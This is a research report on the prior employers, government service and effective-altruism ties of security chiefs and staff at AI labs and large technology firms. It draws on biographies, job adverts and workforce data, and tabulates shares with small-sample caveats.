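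The appointment most likely dates from the second half of 2025. Hill reported that it followed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings's arrival on Anthropic's board in May 2025. It must have come before June 2026, when Clinton spoke at a conference as deputy, according to Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026).

*Vitaly Gudanets*, a biography page from the venture capital firm Lightspeed, describes Gudanets as a partner who backs young security and infrastructure companies. Its account of his career goes straight from Netflix to Lightspeed, and on 4 December 2026 it still did not mention Anthropic.

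His role at Lightspeed is probably part-time. His title is operating partner, and Lightspeed lists him among its "Venture and Operating Partners", most of whom, according to a note on the page, are not employees. They advise the firm and the companies it invests in, which an executive can do alongside a full-time job. If he had left Anthropic for Lightspeed, one would expect the biography to mention his job at Anthropic. Someone probably wrote it around the time he left Netflix and never updated it.

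Clinton's title is weak, indirect evidence that Gudanets had not left. CyberCon's programme still listed Clinton as deputy CISO for a talk on 16 October 2026, *Anthropic CISO session with Jason Clinton*. If Gudanets had left, Clinton would have been an obvious person to take the job back, at least temporarily, though Anthropic could have hired another outsider instead.

In his LinkedIn announcement, which The Stack quoted, Gudanets said he would protect Anthropic's research and help AI development happen "safely and responsibly". As with Stuckey's remark about safe AGI, a new employee might say this whatever his views. A more practical explanation for the appointment is that he and Clinton overlapped at Google for several years, although Google is large enough that they may not have known each other.

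### What official biographies leave out

Clinton's official biography is detailed enough to mention a phrasebook he wrote for the Ruby programming language. It also connects his team's work to the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for matching its safeguards to the dangers of its models. But it omits his ties to effective altruism, which other sources describe. Judging by their official biographies alone, Clinton and Gudanets would look like the same kind of recruit.

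Knight, Stuckey, Laurie, Bolina, Flynn, Hansen and Gudanets have no documented community ties. The lack of any mention in their biographies means very little, because Clinton's biography omitted such ties too. The lack of forum posts or conference talks under their names is slightly better evidence, since that is how Clinton's ties became public, but someone who only donated privately would have neither.

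It is still reasonable to guess that most of them had no strong tie to effective altruism before their appointments. Very few senior security executives took part in the movement, and nothing in these careers makes a tie much more likely. The guess is safest for Laurie, who took his post in 2016, before the community was urging people into security. It is less safe for Knight, who joined a small lab where people often discussed AI risk, and whose reasons for joining are almost undocumented in public sources.

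The omissions make sense given the biographies' purposes. Lightspeed wants founders to trust Gudanets's advice, so its page emphasizes his experience at famous companies and his empathy for the difficulties of building a business. A conference wants to show that its speaker is worth hearing. Neither needs a complete employment history, so the biographies tend to name famous employers but may reduce government work to a phrase such as "public sector".

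There also seems to be no public statement of whom Knight, Stuckey, Flynn or Gudanets reported to, though Clinton reported to Anthropic's chief executive in early 2024. OpenAI made Knight CISO just after its chief technology officer left. The technology chief may have overseen security until then, or the timing may be a coincidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly welcomed Stuckey and later thanked Knight, but chief executives also do this for people who report to someone else.

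## Security chiefs at other AI developers, and a count across the industry

Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, like Google, had large security departments before they trained frontier models, and most of their security chiefs joined for reasons unrelated to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had to find people specifically to protect an AI lab, so their appointments are better evidence of where labs recruit. But the common claim that security leaders come from technology firms and government is often about the whole industry, so it is worth counting both for these two labs and for the industry as a whole.

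### Amazon's FBI veterans

No security chief at the three leading labs is known to have come directly from a government post, but two of Amazon's security chiefs came from the FBI.

Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, had a long career at the FBI and reached its senior executive ranks, according to HumanX's *Steve Schmidt*, a conference biography. An older biography, Billington CyberSecurity Summit's *Stephen E. Schmidt*, adds that he was acting chief technology officer there for a time and led sections responsible for technical surveillance systems and parts of the Cyber Division. From 2010 to 2022 he was CISO of Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Fortune (2023) put his time in that job at 15 years, which doesn't fit those dates and may be his total time at Amazon. He has run security for the whole company since 2022, and was still chief security officer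 on 3 December 2026, when EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* quoted him.

CJ Moses got into security more or less by accident. He told AWS in an interview that the Air Force had moved him to a base in New Jersey to be near his sick father, and because nobody there had planned for him, he ended up in the squadron that ran the base's communications. He became a special agent in the Air Force's investigations office and led technical analysis of computer intrusions at the FBI's Cyber Division, according to Dark Reading's *CJ Moses*. Amazon hired him in December 2007. CRN's *AWS Gets New CISO As Stephen Schmidt Takes Amazon.com Role* reports that he was deputy CISO of AWS twice, and ran its government cloud in between, before he succeeded Stephen Schmidt as its CISO in early 2022. By August 2025 he was CISO of all of Amazon, according to IT Brew's *Amazon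 CISO’s amazing career journey* (2025).

Amazon did recruit both men from government, but it hired them to protect its retail and cloud businesses. Moses had worked there for 14 years before he became a CISO.

Amy Herzog was probably the closest thing Amazon had to a lab security chief. Until June 2025 she was CISO for a group of units including AGI, advertising, devices and media, according to IT Brew's *AWS doubles down on IAM and network protection capabilities at re:Inforce* (2025). She then became CISO of AWS. She had joined Amazon in February 2023 from outside big tech and government. The Org's *Amy Herzog* lists two years as a vice president for data and analytics at the insurer Travelers, and a start-up, Delving, that she co-founded to help people make decisions without leaving Excel.

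### Meta and Microsoft

Meta had a chief security officer, Alex Stamos, until 2018, and then nobody with an equivalent title for nearly four years. In June 2022 it made Guy Rosen its first CISO, as Reuters' *Meta names Guy Rosen chief information security officer* (2022) reported. Rosen joined in 2013, when the company bought Onavo, a web analytics firm he had co-founded and led. Before becoming CISO he ran product safety and integrity, which mostly means protecting users from harmful content and abuse, and he kept that work in the new role. A good part of his job was therefore outside lab security as defined here.

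Rosen announced in June 2026 that he was leaving. His successor, Assaf Keren, had been chief security officer at Qualtrics, a business software company, since March 2024. Before that he spent nine years at the payments company PayPal, where he rose to CISO, according to SecurityWeek's *Assaf Keren Appointed New CISO of Meta*. The Next Web's *Meta hires Assaf Keren from Qualtrics and PayPal* (2026) adds that he had founded two cybersecurity companies and sat on a cyber panel at the Monetary Authority of Singapore. Keren was due to take over gradually, so he probably has full responsibility as of December 2026.

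Keren could reasonably count as a lab appointment. He is security chief for all of Meta, but the company was already a frontier developer when it hired him, and his announcement began with "building AI at the frontier".

Microsoft made a more surprising choice in Igor Tsyganskiy, who had never been a CISO, as The Stack pointed out. He joined in September 2023 from the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, where he had run the technology behind its investing, and about four months later he replaced Bret Arsenault, who had been CISO for 14 years. Tsyganskiy's earlier jobs were in technology at SAP, Salesforce and the software firm WideOrbit. At least one Bridgewater colleague seems to have followed him to Microsoft. Michael Srihari joined in 2024 and later became one of Tsyganskiy's two "operating CISOs", according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names New Operating CISOs in Strategic Move to Strengthen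 Cyberdefense*.

Microsoft also has a deputy CISO for AI, Yonatan Zunger, whose role is closer than Tsyganskiy's to that of a lab's security chief. But he is one of several deputies, each responsible for a different part of the company. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names Deputy CISOs, Governance Council to Manage Security Push* reported that the company was putting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers into its security overhaul. With that many engineers, Microsoft could staff a new AI security group large enough for RAND's SL4 benchmark without hiring from outside.

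### xAI, SpaceX and Mistral

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, seems to have no publicly named CISO. The most senior security employee with a public profile is a senior director whom The Org lists only as *Bruce A*. He runs crisis management, insider-threat detection, investigations, threat intelligence and compliance. He came from X, formerly Twitter, which Elon Musk also controls, so the move may have been little more than a transfer.

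His earlier career was mostly in government. He spent ten years at the FBI, partly on counterintelligence, and had been a Marine Corps intelligence officer, a software engineer at the consultancy Accenture and chief ranger of a national park in Hawaii. The FBI background suits his job, which is mainly about people and investigations. Someone else may well lead the engineering work to protect xAI's computers and model weights.

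Since February 2026 xAI has been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which has its own security chiefs. Comparably's profiles list Drew Orsinger as chief security officer and Umer Khan as vice president of information technology and security. Orsinger joined in 2017 and Khan in 2013. Neither profile includes an earlier employer, and there seems to be no public account of how involved either is with xAI.

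Mistral, the French developer, doesn't seem to have publicly named a security chief either. It has advertised in Paris for an *Information & Security Officer* in its engineering and infrastructure department, and in March 2026 for a *Security Compliance, Lead* in its legal department. The adverts don't establish who was in charge of its security staff.

### Sixteen chiefs under four rules

The table covers people who led security at a frontier developer or at a company that owns one. It leaves out Stamos and Arsenault, who left their posts before Meta and Microsoft were training frontier models of their own. It also leaves out deputies such as Zunger, and it omits Khan because Orsinger has the more senior title. It includes the xAI director because there was no one more senior to list.

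The table also omits Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, two start-ups founded by former OpenAI executives, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. These companies may have publicly named security chiefs that the count missed. The results apply to a group of large American companies and DeepMind, and Chinese developers in particular might look quite different.

A company-wide chief's "last employer" is the last organisation they worked for before joining the company. "Large technology firm" includes any technology company with thousands of staff, so Palantir, Netflix, PayPal and Qualtrics qualify.

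| Chief | Protects | Last employer | Longest employer | Government service | Community tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Knight, OpenAI | Lab | Agitator (start-up) | Unclear | None known | None known |
| Dane Stuckey, OpenAI | Lab | Palantir | Palantir | Probable | None known |
| Ben Laurie, Google DeepMind | Lab | Google | Probably Google | None known | None known |
| Vijay Bolina, Google DeepMind | Lab | Unclear | Unclear | Probable | None known |
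| John Flynn, Google DeepMind | Lab | Amazon | Google or another large technology firm | Peace Corps only | None known |
| Jason Clinton, Anthropic | Lab | Google | Google | None known | Yes |
| Vitaly Gudanets, Anthropic | Lab | Netflix | Google | None known | None known |
| Bruce A., xAI | Lab | X | FBI | Yes | None known |
| Royal Hansen, Google | Company | A financial firm | A financial firm | None known | None known |
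| Steve Schmidt, Amazon | Company | FBI | Probably FBI | Yes | None known |
| CJ Moses, Amazon | Company | FBI | FBI or Air Force | Yes | None known |
| Amy Herzog, Amazon | Several units, including AGI | Delving (start-up) | Unclear | None known | None known |
| Guy Rosen, Meta | Company | Onavo (start-up) | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| Assaf Keren, Meta | Company | Qualtrics | PayPal | Advisory panel only | None known |
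| Igor Tsyganskiy, Microsoft | Company | Bridgewater (hedge fund) | Bridgewater or SAP | None known | None known |
| Drew Orsinger, SpaceX | Company | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None known |

Rosen's government service is unclear. Calcalist's *Guy Rosen, Meta’s CISO and top Israeli executive, announces departure* describes him as Israeli, and most Israelis do compulsory military service, but Security Magazine's *Guy Rosen named CISO at Meta* (2022) mentions only "operational and analyst roles" before Onavo. If he was a conscript, whether that should count as government service depends on what he did.

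Bolina appears in AI Security Forum's *AI Sec Forum People*, on the list for its 2025 event in Las Vegas, and the forum's speakers include people from the AI safety community. His appearance does not count as a community tie because the rule covers only ties from before he took the job, and the list describes him as a former DeepMind CISO.

Five people are disputed cases:

- Laurie transferred within Google, and much of his job was probably about transparency.
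- Bruce A. may not be xAI's top security person.
- Stuckey came from Palantir, which fits awkwardly among technology firms.
- Keren's employers were a mid-sized software company and a payments company, and he could belong with the lab chiefs.
- Herzog protected advertising and devices as well as AI.

The next table gives the shares for everyone, the eight lab chiefs, the seven lab chiefs at the three leading labs, the other eight people, and the 11 people left after removing the disputed cases. The employer rows omit people whose employer is unclear. The rows for government service and community ties include everyone and count "unclear" and "none known" as no, so the true figures could be higher.

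| Rule | All 16 | Lab chiefs (8) | Three leading labs (7) | Company chiefs (8) | Undisputed cases (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last employer: large technology firm | 7 of 14 (50%) | 6 of 7 (86%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 1 of 7 (14%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Last employer: government | 2 of 14 (14%) | 0 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 7 (29%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Longest employer: large technology firm | 6 of 10 (60%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
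| Longest employer: government | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Government service, definite | 3 of 16 (19%) | 1 of 8 (13%) | 0 of 7 | 2 of 8 (25%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Government service, definite or probable | 5 of 16 (31%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| Community tie | 1 of 16 (6%) | 1 of 8 (13%) | 1 of 7 (14%) | 0 of 8 | 1 of 11 (9%) |

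### Did they mostly come from big technology firms?

Of the people hired to protect a lab, six of the seven whose last employer is known came from a large technology firm, with Knight the exception. Excluding the disputed cases, the count is three of four. Classifying people by their longest employer instead of their last gives much the same result.

Four of the seven security chiefs at the three leading labs (Laurie, Flynn, Clinton and Gudanets) had worked at Google, more than at any other company. DeepMind, which Google owns, hired two of them, so the count partly reflects Google hiring from within or rehiring a former employee. But both of Anthropic's chiefs had also spent more than a decade at Google.

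The claim does not hold for the company-wide chiefs. Among those whose last employer is known, only Keren came from a large technology firm, and the others came from the FBI, finance or start-ups. This is slightly odd, since the firms that supplied so many of the labs' chiefs hired most of their own from elsewhere.

This result depends heavily on ignoring promotions, though. Schmidt, Moses and Rosen had each worked for years inside the company before taking charge of its security. Using the job immediately before that promotion would move all three into the technology class. The share for the whole table would rise from 7 of 14 to 10 of 14 (71 per cent), or 11 if Tsyganskiy's first four months at Microsoft count, and nobody would have come directly from government. Both methods are defensible, since the outside employer better shows where a company got its people and the previous job better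 shows what they had been doing lately.

### Did they mostly come from government?

None of the lab chiefs whose last employer is known came directly from government. Across the whole table, government was the last employer of two people and the longest employer of three. Combining the two parts of the claim hides this. Across all 16 people, "big technology firms and government" covers 9 of the 14 known last employers, or 64 per cent, which seems to support both parts. For the lab chiefs it covers 86 per cent, all of them from big technology firms.

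Past government service is more common. Three people, all FBI veterans, definitely have it, and Stuckey and Bolina probably do. Counting Flynn's time in the Peace Corps would bring the total to 6 of 16, and counting Keren's advisory panel would make it 7. No chief in the table is known to have worked for the NSA, though Stuckey's and Bolina's biographies are too vague to rule it out. A reasonable version of the claim is that labs hired their chiefs from large technology firms, and that some of those chiefs had worked in government earlier.

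### The single community tie

Clinton is the only chief with a documented community tie. The figure for the whole table, 6 per cent, is unfairly low as a measure of the community's influence, because Zabel and Muehlhauser did not publish their appeal until 2019. By then Schmidt, Moses, Rosen and Orsinger had joined their companies and Laurie had taken his post, so the appeal could not have affected their decisions.

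The share also depends on who counts as a chief. Ladish and DasSarma had security duties at Anthropic in 2022, before it had a CISO, and both had links to the community. Counting them would raise the share of lab chiefs with such links from 1 in 8 to 3 in 10. All three would be from Anthropic, so the higher share would be evidence about that company's early years, not about labs in general.

### What so few cases can prove

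Each of the seven lab chiefs with a known last employer accounts for 14 percentage points. Bolina's last employer is not known. If he turned out to have come directly from a government agency, the technology share would fall from 86 to 75 per cent, and the finding that no lab chief came directly from government would be wrong.

A rough calculation shows the uncertainty. If each chief a lab appoints has the same chance of coming from a large technology firm, six out of seven is compatible with any chance from about 42 per cent to almost 100 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval). Likewise, none out of seven from government is compatible with a chance as high as 41 per cent.

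The calculation is generous because it treats the appointments as independent. Clinton and Gudanets overlapped at Google and now work together. Schmidt and Moses both worked on the FBI's cyber investigations and may have known each other there. If one person in either pair helped to recruit the other, that pair's two entries in the table are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

The count also can't show that labs preferred people from large technology firms. Few other employers have security departments big enough for someone to have managed hundreds of people, so labs that chose purely on experience would probably have hired chiefs with similar backgrounds. A chief is also an unusual hire and only one member of a much larger team, so the count may not reflect where the rest of the team came from.

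## Staff profiles, job adverts and appointments: where the wider teams came from

The security chiefs are a handful of people, but a large lab's security team probably has hundreds. RAND's benchmark for SL3 works out at 5 per cent of headcount working in security, for any company with more than about 500 staff. *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, puts Anthropic at 4,747 employees in June 2026, and OpenAI has more than 4,000. At 5 per cent, Anthropic would have about 240 security staff and OpenAI at least 200. Neither company seems to have published how many security staff it has or where they worked before.

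### Six careers below the chiefs

Shahzeb Jiwani leads risk management and cybersecurity work at Anthropic. *Shahzeb Jiwani*, a speaker biography from the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, traces his career back to Deloitte, where he set up security systems for large organisations and audited the IT of public companies. He then worked on compliance at Nuna Health, a health-data company, and dealt with the US Department of Health and Human Services to ensure Nuna's products met its security rules. His last job before Anthropic was head of security and compliance at Dialpad, which sells business phone software. He has degrees in accounting and information systems. He does not obviously fit the common account of where labs recruited, since he came up through consulting and start-ups and dealt with government only from the outside.

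Xiaoran Wang fits the account better. According to The Org's *Xiaoran Wang*, Wang was a product security engineer at Salesforce, held several security jobs at Google, and then headed product and offensive security at the stock-trading company Robinhood. Wang's title at Anthropic is "Member of Technical Staff", which about 80 per cent of the company's engineers share. Wang presumably still works on security, but the title doesn't confirm it, and the use of such a general title makes Anthropic's security engineers hard to count from outside.

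The table covers people whose security work at one of the three leading labs is on public record, but who have not been the lab's security chief. It adds Jiwani and Wang to four people from earlier sections. It omits Ben Mann because he co-founded Anthropic and so was not recruited.

| Person | Lab | Last employer | Longest employer | Government service | Community tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
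| Jeffrey Ladish | Anthropic | Gordian (his own consultancy) | Unclear | None known | Yes |
| Nova DasSarma | Anthropic | Start-up | Unclear | None known | Yes |
| Wim van der Schoot | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | None known | Probable |
| Shahzeb Jiwani | Anthropic | Dialpad | Unclear | None known | None known |
| Xiaoran Wang | Anthropic | Robinhood | Unclear | None known | None known |
| Aristedes Mahairas | OpenAI | Unclear | FBI | Yes | None known |

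Three of these six people have a definite or probable community tie, compared with one of the sixteen chiefs. The difference comes almost entirely from where their names were found. Ladish and DasSarma talked about their work to audiences in or near effective altruism, and van der Schoot helped prompt a book club on the movement's forum. The other three, who have no known tie, appeared in a privacy association's speaker list, a company directory and a news article.

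Even if the six were a random sample, three out of six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 12 to 88 per cent. Collecting more names in the same way would narrow that range but not make it more reliable, because people who speak at conferences about compliance are easier to find than people who study intrusions. Five of the six are from Anthropic and none is from Google DeepMind.

The sample can only establish that some routes exist. Of the four known last employers, only Robinhood could count as a large technology firm, and it could equally be called a brokerage. Consultancies and mid-sized software companies have also supplied at least some security staff, though the common account leaves them out.

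### Workforce data

Several companies compile employment histories, mostly from LinkedIn, and count moves between employers. Their published figures all cover the labs' hiring in general, without separating out security teams.

The most detailed count covers Anthropic's staff. Machine Heart's *Anthropic’s Hiring Secret* reports that a researcher who posts as seb@hiiinternet collected the 5,306 LinkedIn profiles that listed Anthropic as a current employer and picked out 1,680 people in engineering jobs. Google was by far their most common previous employer. Stripe, Databricks, Snowflake and Palantir also supplied sizeable groups. Only about 94 of the engineers, or less than 6 per cent, came from OpenAI and DeepMind combined.

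Roughly 20 per cent of the engineers had some background in security. That would be about 340 people, well above the 240 that RAND's benchmark implies, but it is not the size of the security team. The count may include people who have moved to other work, such as an engineer who once secured a payments system and now runs training clusters. It also leaves out compliance, physical security and anyone else without an engineering job.

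The researcher's figures on experience are probably more useful. The median engineer had worked for 12.2 years before joining, and only 50 of the 1,680 had less than three years' experience. Among the 172 with less than six years, about 6 per cent, or about ten people, had come through fellowships in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The typical young recruit joined a research or safety team, not security. The researcher seems to have looked for this route only among younger staff, so the count would miss an older engineer with ties like Clinton's.

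More than half of the engineers had joined within the past year, so few of the current staff were there in 2022, the year Ladish and DasSarma recall.

The best figures for OpenAI come from Business Insider's analysis of data from Live Data Technologies, another workforce-data firm. Two summaries of that analysis, TalentProfile's *OpenAI Talent Pipeline 2026* (2026) and Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*, report that Google supplied about a quarter of new hires, and that nearly half of the people OpenAI hired between 2023 and 2026 came from Google, Meta, Apple or Microsoft. Google's share seems to have been high from the start. Soon after ChatGPT launched, Business Insider published a count, from different data firms, of about 59 former Google employees and 34 former Meta employees among a little over 200 staff.

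SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks more than 650 million professionals, named Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Stripe as the main sources of talent for AI labs. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. A later analysis by Zeki Data, which Fortune (2026) reported in August, also found that OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining engineers while DeepMind was losing them. If security staff moved in the same way, some of those hired from another lab would have learned security before they worked there, probably at a large technology firm.

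All these datasets depend on how people describe themselves online. SignalFire warns that LinkedIn profiles can be inaccurate or have incomplete dates. Security staff often avoid posting their work history, so the data probably understate recruitment from government.

Revelio's headcount, by contrast, may be too high. It includes 133 Anthropic employees in sub-Saharan Africa, where it puts the median salary at $14,000. Some of these people may work for suppliers, or may have listed Anthropic as an employer without working there. Revelio's breakdown of departments also has no category for research. Its count for early 2024 is 878 employees, nearly three times the figure of about 300 used earlier to judge the size of Clinton's team. On Revelio's figure, RAND's SL3 benchmark would have been 44 people, and the "few dozen" security staff Ladish described might have fallen slightly short of it.

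Google was the most common source of engineers at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and also of security chiefs. Security engineers probably came from similar places. Bodyguards, auditors and investigators probably didn't, because most of them learn their work outside Google.

### Requirements in seven job adverts

Job adverts show what experience a lab was willing to pay for, even when its staff haven't published biographies. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) warn that one listing might produce one hire, ten or none. They also point out that an advert describes a role the company wants to fill, not its current staff.

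Anthropic's recent security adverts range from *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026), a hands-on job protecting employees' devices and accounts, to *Head of Security Risk*, who would build a team of four to six people. Others include *Staff+ Security Engineer, Risk Engineering*, *Engineering Manager, Cloud Security* and *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2025), which Anthropic was still updating in August 2026. OpenAI's *Offensive Security Agent Engineer* would build AI agents that attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The Google DeepMind advert, *Strategy & Operations Senior Manager, Global Security*, is older and was on a jobs site in mid-2025.

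| Job | Experience | Main skills | Government experience or clearance | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, corporate security engineer | No number of years | Hardening devices, controlling access, scripting | Not mentioned | "Care for Anthropic's mission" required |
| Anthropic, application security engineer | 7+ years preferred | Finding flaws, writing production software | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
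| Anthropic, risk engineer | 8+ years required | Programming, broad security engineering, judging severity | Not mentioned | "Passion for AI safety" required |
| Anthropic, cloud security manager | 4+ years managing, 5+ hands-on | Cloud systems, assessing threats | Not mentioned | Familiarity with concepts and frameworks |
| Anthropic, head of security risk | 15+ years, at least 5 leading people | Quantifying risk, advising executives | Not mentioned | Only security risks specific to AI, as a bonus |
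| OpenAI, offensive security engineer | "Substantial", no number of years | Attacking cloud systems, building AI agents | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; AI or data science background a bonus |
| Google DeepMind, security operations manager | Leadership experience, no number of years | Physical and information security, managing suppliers | Government experience an advantage | Not mentioned |

The experience requirements excluded almost all recent graduates. Two more Anthropic adverts set similar minimums, with *Senior Software Security Engineer* listing at least five years and *Staff Software Security Engineer* at least seven. The biggest technology companies also hire few new graduates, who made up only 7 per cent of their hires according to SignalFire. Under these requirements, someone who read the 2019 appeal as a student would only recently have become eligible for many of the labs' jobs.

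Some of the preferred experience is hard to get outside a large company such as Google or Stripe. For the corporate security job, Anthropic would like someone who has imposed a new restriction on many users after working out what it would break. For application security, it would like someone who has run a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) or a similar programme at scale.

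The head of security risk could have a quite different background. Anthropic welcomed experience of stress testing in finance or critical infrastructure, and the job's core skill is estimating the likelihood and size of losses, which banks and insurers have long done. Jiwani's background in consulting and compliance would be most useful in this part of security.

None of the seven adverts mentions a security clearance, which is a government's permission to handle its secrets. This is only weak evidence about whether the labs want former government staff. Model weights are company property, not classified information, so engineers can protect them without a clearance, and requiring one would rule out most people at the companies the labs recruit from. Anthropic also sponsors visas. A former military hacker who had also built production software could be a strong candidate for OpenAI's offensive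 security job. Both that job and Anthropic's corporate security job can be done from Washington, DC, which may make them easier for former government staff to take.

Three of Anthropic's five adverts in the table mention AI safety or the company's mission, but they mostly ask for an attitude, such as a passion for safety, which applicants can have or claim without knowing the literature on AI risk. Only the cloud security manager advert requires familiarity with AI safety concepts, which a good manager could acquire fairly quickly. The OpenAI and DeepMind adverts don't mention this requirement. Lindsay, in *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, similarly describes OpenAI's safety hiring as traditional security.

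Someone who had spent years reading about AI risk would probably write a more convincing answer to one question on Anthropic's application form, which asks why the candidate wants to work there. Anthropic says it values the response highly and suggests 200 to 400 words. According to its guide for candidates, engineers then face a coding test, a system design exercise, a discussion of a past project, two days of further interviews and reference checks. None of these stages is specifically about AI risk. A community tie could plausibly decide between two qualified candidates, but it would not get an unqualified one through the coding test.

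Anthropic has a four-month fellowship in AI security and safety research that is open to people regardless of previous experience. Fellows study how AI can help defenders, mainly on systems outside the company, so they don't count as staff protecting the lab. The fellowship could still lead to such a job.

### Former officials who defend, advise or sell

Companies announce the appointment of a famous general because they want people to know about it, but they have no such reason to announce hiring a counterintelligence investigator. News reports therefore overrepresent former officials who advise or represent the labs relative to those who protect them.

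In a recent example, OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll senior counselor for national security modernization on 2 November 2026, two months after he left office as US Secretary of the Army. He will advise governments, companies and allies on using AI in national and cyber security, and help OpenAI's own teams understand what national-security institutions need. There is no sign that he will be responsible for OpenAI's defences. In *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026), Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, said the company was continuing to hire officials to strengthen its relationship and business with government.

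Former NSA director Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, partly to help oversee cybersecurity threats, according to McKay in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. But Lovelace (2025) describes him as a facilitator for collaboration between spy agencies and AI developers. A director with his experience can ask management difficult questions about its defences and can probably get help from his contacts.

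| Person | Government background | Position | Relation to lab security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristedes Mahairas | FBI | Corporate security, OpenAI | Defends the lab |
| Paul Nakasone | Army, NSA | Board member, OpenAI | Oversees it |
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | Senior counselor, OpenAI | Advises on AI in national security |
| Katrina Mulligan | Defense and Justice departments, intelligence | National security policy and partnerships, OpenAI | Makes policy and works with government |
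| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council | Head of national security, Anthropic | Probably makes policy and works with government |

Sunnylands' *Katrina Mulligan* credits Mulligan with more than 15 years in senior government roles. Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025) lists her under OpenAI for Government, on a panel with Chhabra about AI and national security. Chhabra probably works on policy rather than his company's own security, despite the title "head of national security", since his previous job was coordinating technology and national-security policy at the White House.

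Labs also recruit people with national-security experience to serve government customers. In March 2026 Denain and Hutcheson found that OpenAI and Anthropic each had ten open government sales jobs, of which one at OpenAI and two at Anthropic specifically targeted national security. For a job managing projects for such customers, OpenAI wanted at least ten years in national-security consulting, delivery leadership or senior programme management. This demand for a national-security background is much more explicit than anything in the seven security adverts, but the job does not involve protecting OpenAI itself.

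The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security, and had sped up that work after accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of copying its models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) lists among the changes closer vetting of staff, fingerprint scans, and restrictions that kept employees from learning about projects they were not working on. McKay's account of the same report adds that OpenAI "hired cybersecurity veterans from the defense world". Neither summary gives the number hired. The only recruits named in either are Nakasone, a board member, and Stuckey, an executive who came from Palantir, a software company that does a lot of defence work. OpenAI may well have hired others, but these two alone would be weak evidence that it recruited widely from defence.

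The evidence of government recruitment is better for the parts of security that deal with people. Mahairas and xAI's senior security director, both FBI veterans, work in those areas, as do some of the unnamed intelligence recruits at Anthropic whom Constantin described. Only one of the seven adverts, DeepMind's, treats government experience as an advantage, and it is for a job covering physical as well as information security.

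An investigator who suspects an employee of passing secrets to a foreign government has to question colleagues, protect evidence and avoid accusing the wrong person. FBI counterintelligence agents have experience with this work that most software engineers lack. So government probably supplied a larger share of these specialists than of the engineers, but there is no public count of either group.

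### Engineers moved from other work

Some of the people who protect a lab were already working there. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. Reuters attributed this to one person familiar with the matter, in a story that AsiaOne published. Two people said he had recently taken charge of an initiative to secure the company's internal systems.

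Reuters did not say how many production engineers OpenAI has, or whether the move was permanent. If it had only 400, a quarter would be 100 people, as many as RAND recommends for a whole security team at SL4. OpenAI might therefore have put more people on security work in a month than it had hired for its security team in several years.

It would be hard to include these engineers in any count of recruits, because their last employer before the security work was OpenAI itself. Before joining OpenAI, they probably worked in much the same places as its other staff, so the figure of nearly half from four large technology firms may describe them better than it describes security specialists. They did not have to meet the requirements in a security advert. Clinton took 18 months to retrain software engineers for his team at Google, and OpenAI's engineers can't have had anything like that before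 they started. But they already knew the systems they were supposed to fix, which a new recruit from Google would have had to learn.

Reassignment also means that a shortage of security experts may not strictly limit what a lab can do. A company with thousands of capable engineers can move some of them to security work if its leaders think it matters enough. It would still need specialists to decide what to build and to investigate intrusions.

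DeepMind can draw on a much bigger pool of people inside the same company. Google's ownership suggests this arrangement, and DeepMind's advert for a security operations manager is direct evidence of it. The manager would work closely with Google's physical and information security teams, align DeepMind's incident handling with Google's, and make sure that DeepMind received "professional and measurable services" from Google and outside suppliers.

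### Outside firms, bug hunters and AI

Outside specialists have worked on lab security from early on. Ladish, for example, worked for Anthropic through his own consultancy. Their involvement is now more organised. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would join its own teams for a "security sprint", using OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in its systems. At about the same time, it raised its largest reward for outsiders who report exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000, as Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*.

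The staff who run Anthropic's bug bounty try to build lasting relationships with independent hackers. A hacker may help protect a lab without applying for a job there or having to say where they worked before. Every count of where labs recruited therefore leaves out contractors and bug hunters, and the public record doesn't show whether they include former intelligence officers, teenagers or people with strong community ties.

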